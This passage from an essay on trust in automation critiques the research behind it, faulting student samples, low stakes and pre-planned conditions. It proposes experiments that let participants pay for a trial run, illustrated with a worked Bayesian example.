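Few of these experiments involved trained operators. McGuirl and Sarter studied 30 instructor pilots and Sadler and colleagues studied 12 airline pilots, but most of the others relied on students, who are much easier to find, or people recruited online. *Leading the Convoy* compared civilians and soldiers choosing convoy routes. It had 126 undergraduates, with an average age of 19, but only 29 members of special operations forces, with an average age of 38. Experience could help operators recognise a bad recommendation, or make them slower to abandon a system that has worked well for them.

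The stakes were also low. In the loan experiment by Nizri and colleagues, the average bonus was 31 cents on top of a two-dollar payment. The pilots worked in simulators, where a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. Real danger might make people check more carefully, but it might also make them defer to the machine so that they are blamed less if something goes wrong. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

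None of these experiments tested truly unanticipated conditions, because researchers had planned each change and often told participants what to expect. Okamura and Yamada's participants knew that the weather could affect the drone, and many still relied on it during the storm. People would probably not do better with no warning and no gauge showing the decline.

Benk and Sokol argue that this gap is hard to close, because researchers can measure trust calibration only if they know the right answers and fix the choices in advance. Outside an experiment, an operator can often take a small step first, as Ingenuity's team did when it tested a faster rotor speed on the ground. Someone who can only accept or reject a recommendation doesn't have that option.

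Researchers could include such choices and still have a standard of correct behaviour. They could plan a surprise and offer participants a trial run before the mission. In the earlier deployment example, the operator doesn't know whether the system's chance of success is 95% or 70%, and each is equally likely. If one harmless trial succeeds, the estimate rises from 82.5% to about 84%, and the operator should send the system. If the trial fails, the estimate falls to about 74%, below the threshold, and the operator should not send it. The trial is therefore worth about 0.06 per mission. By varying the charge for a trial, researchers could measure whether people test an unfamiliar system when testing is worthwhile, as well as whether they trust it.
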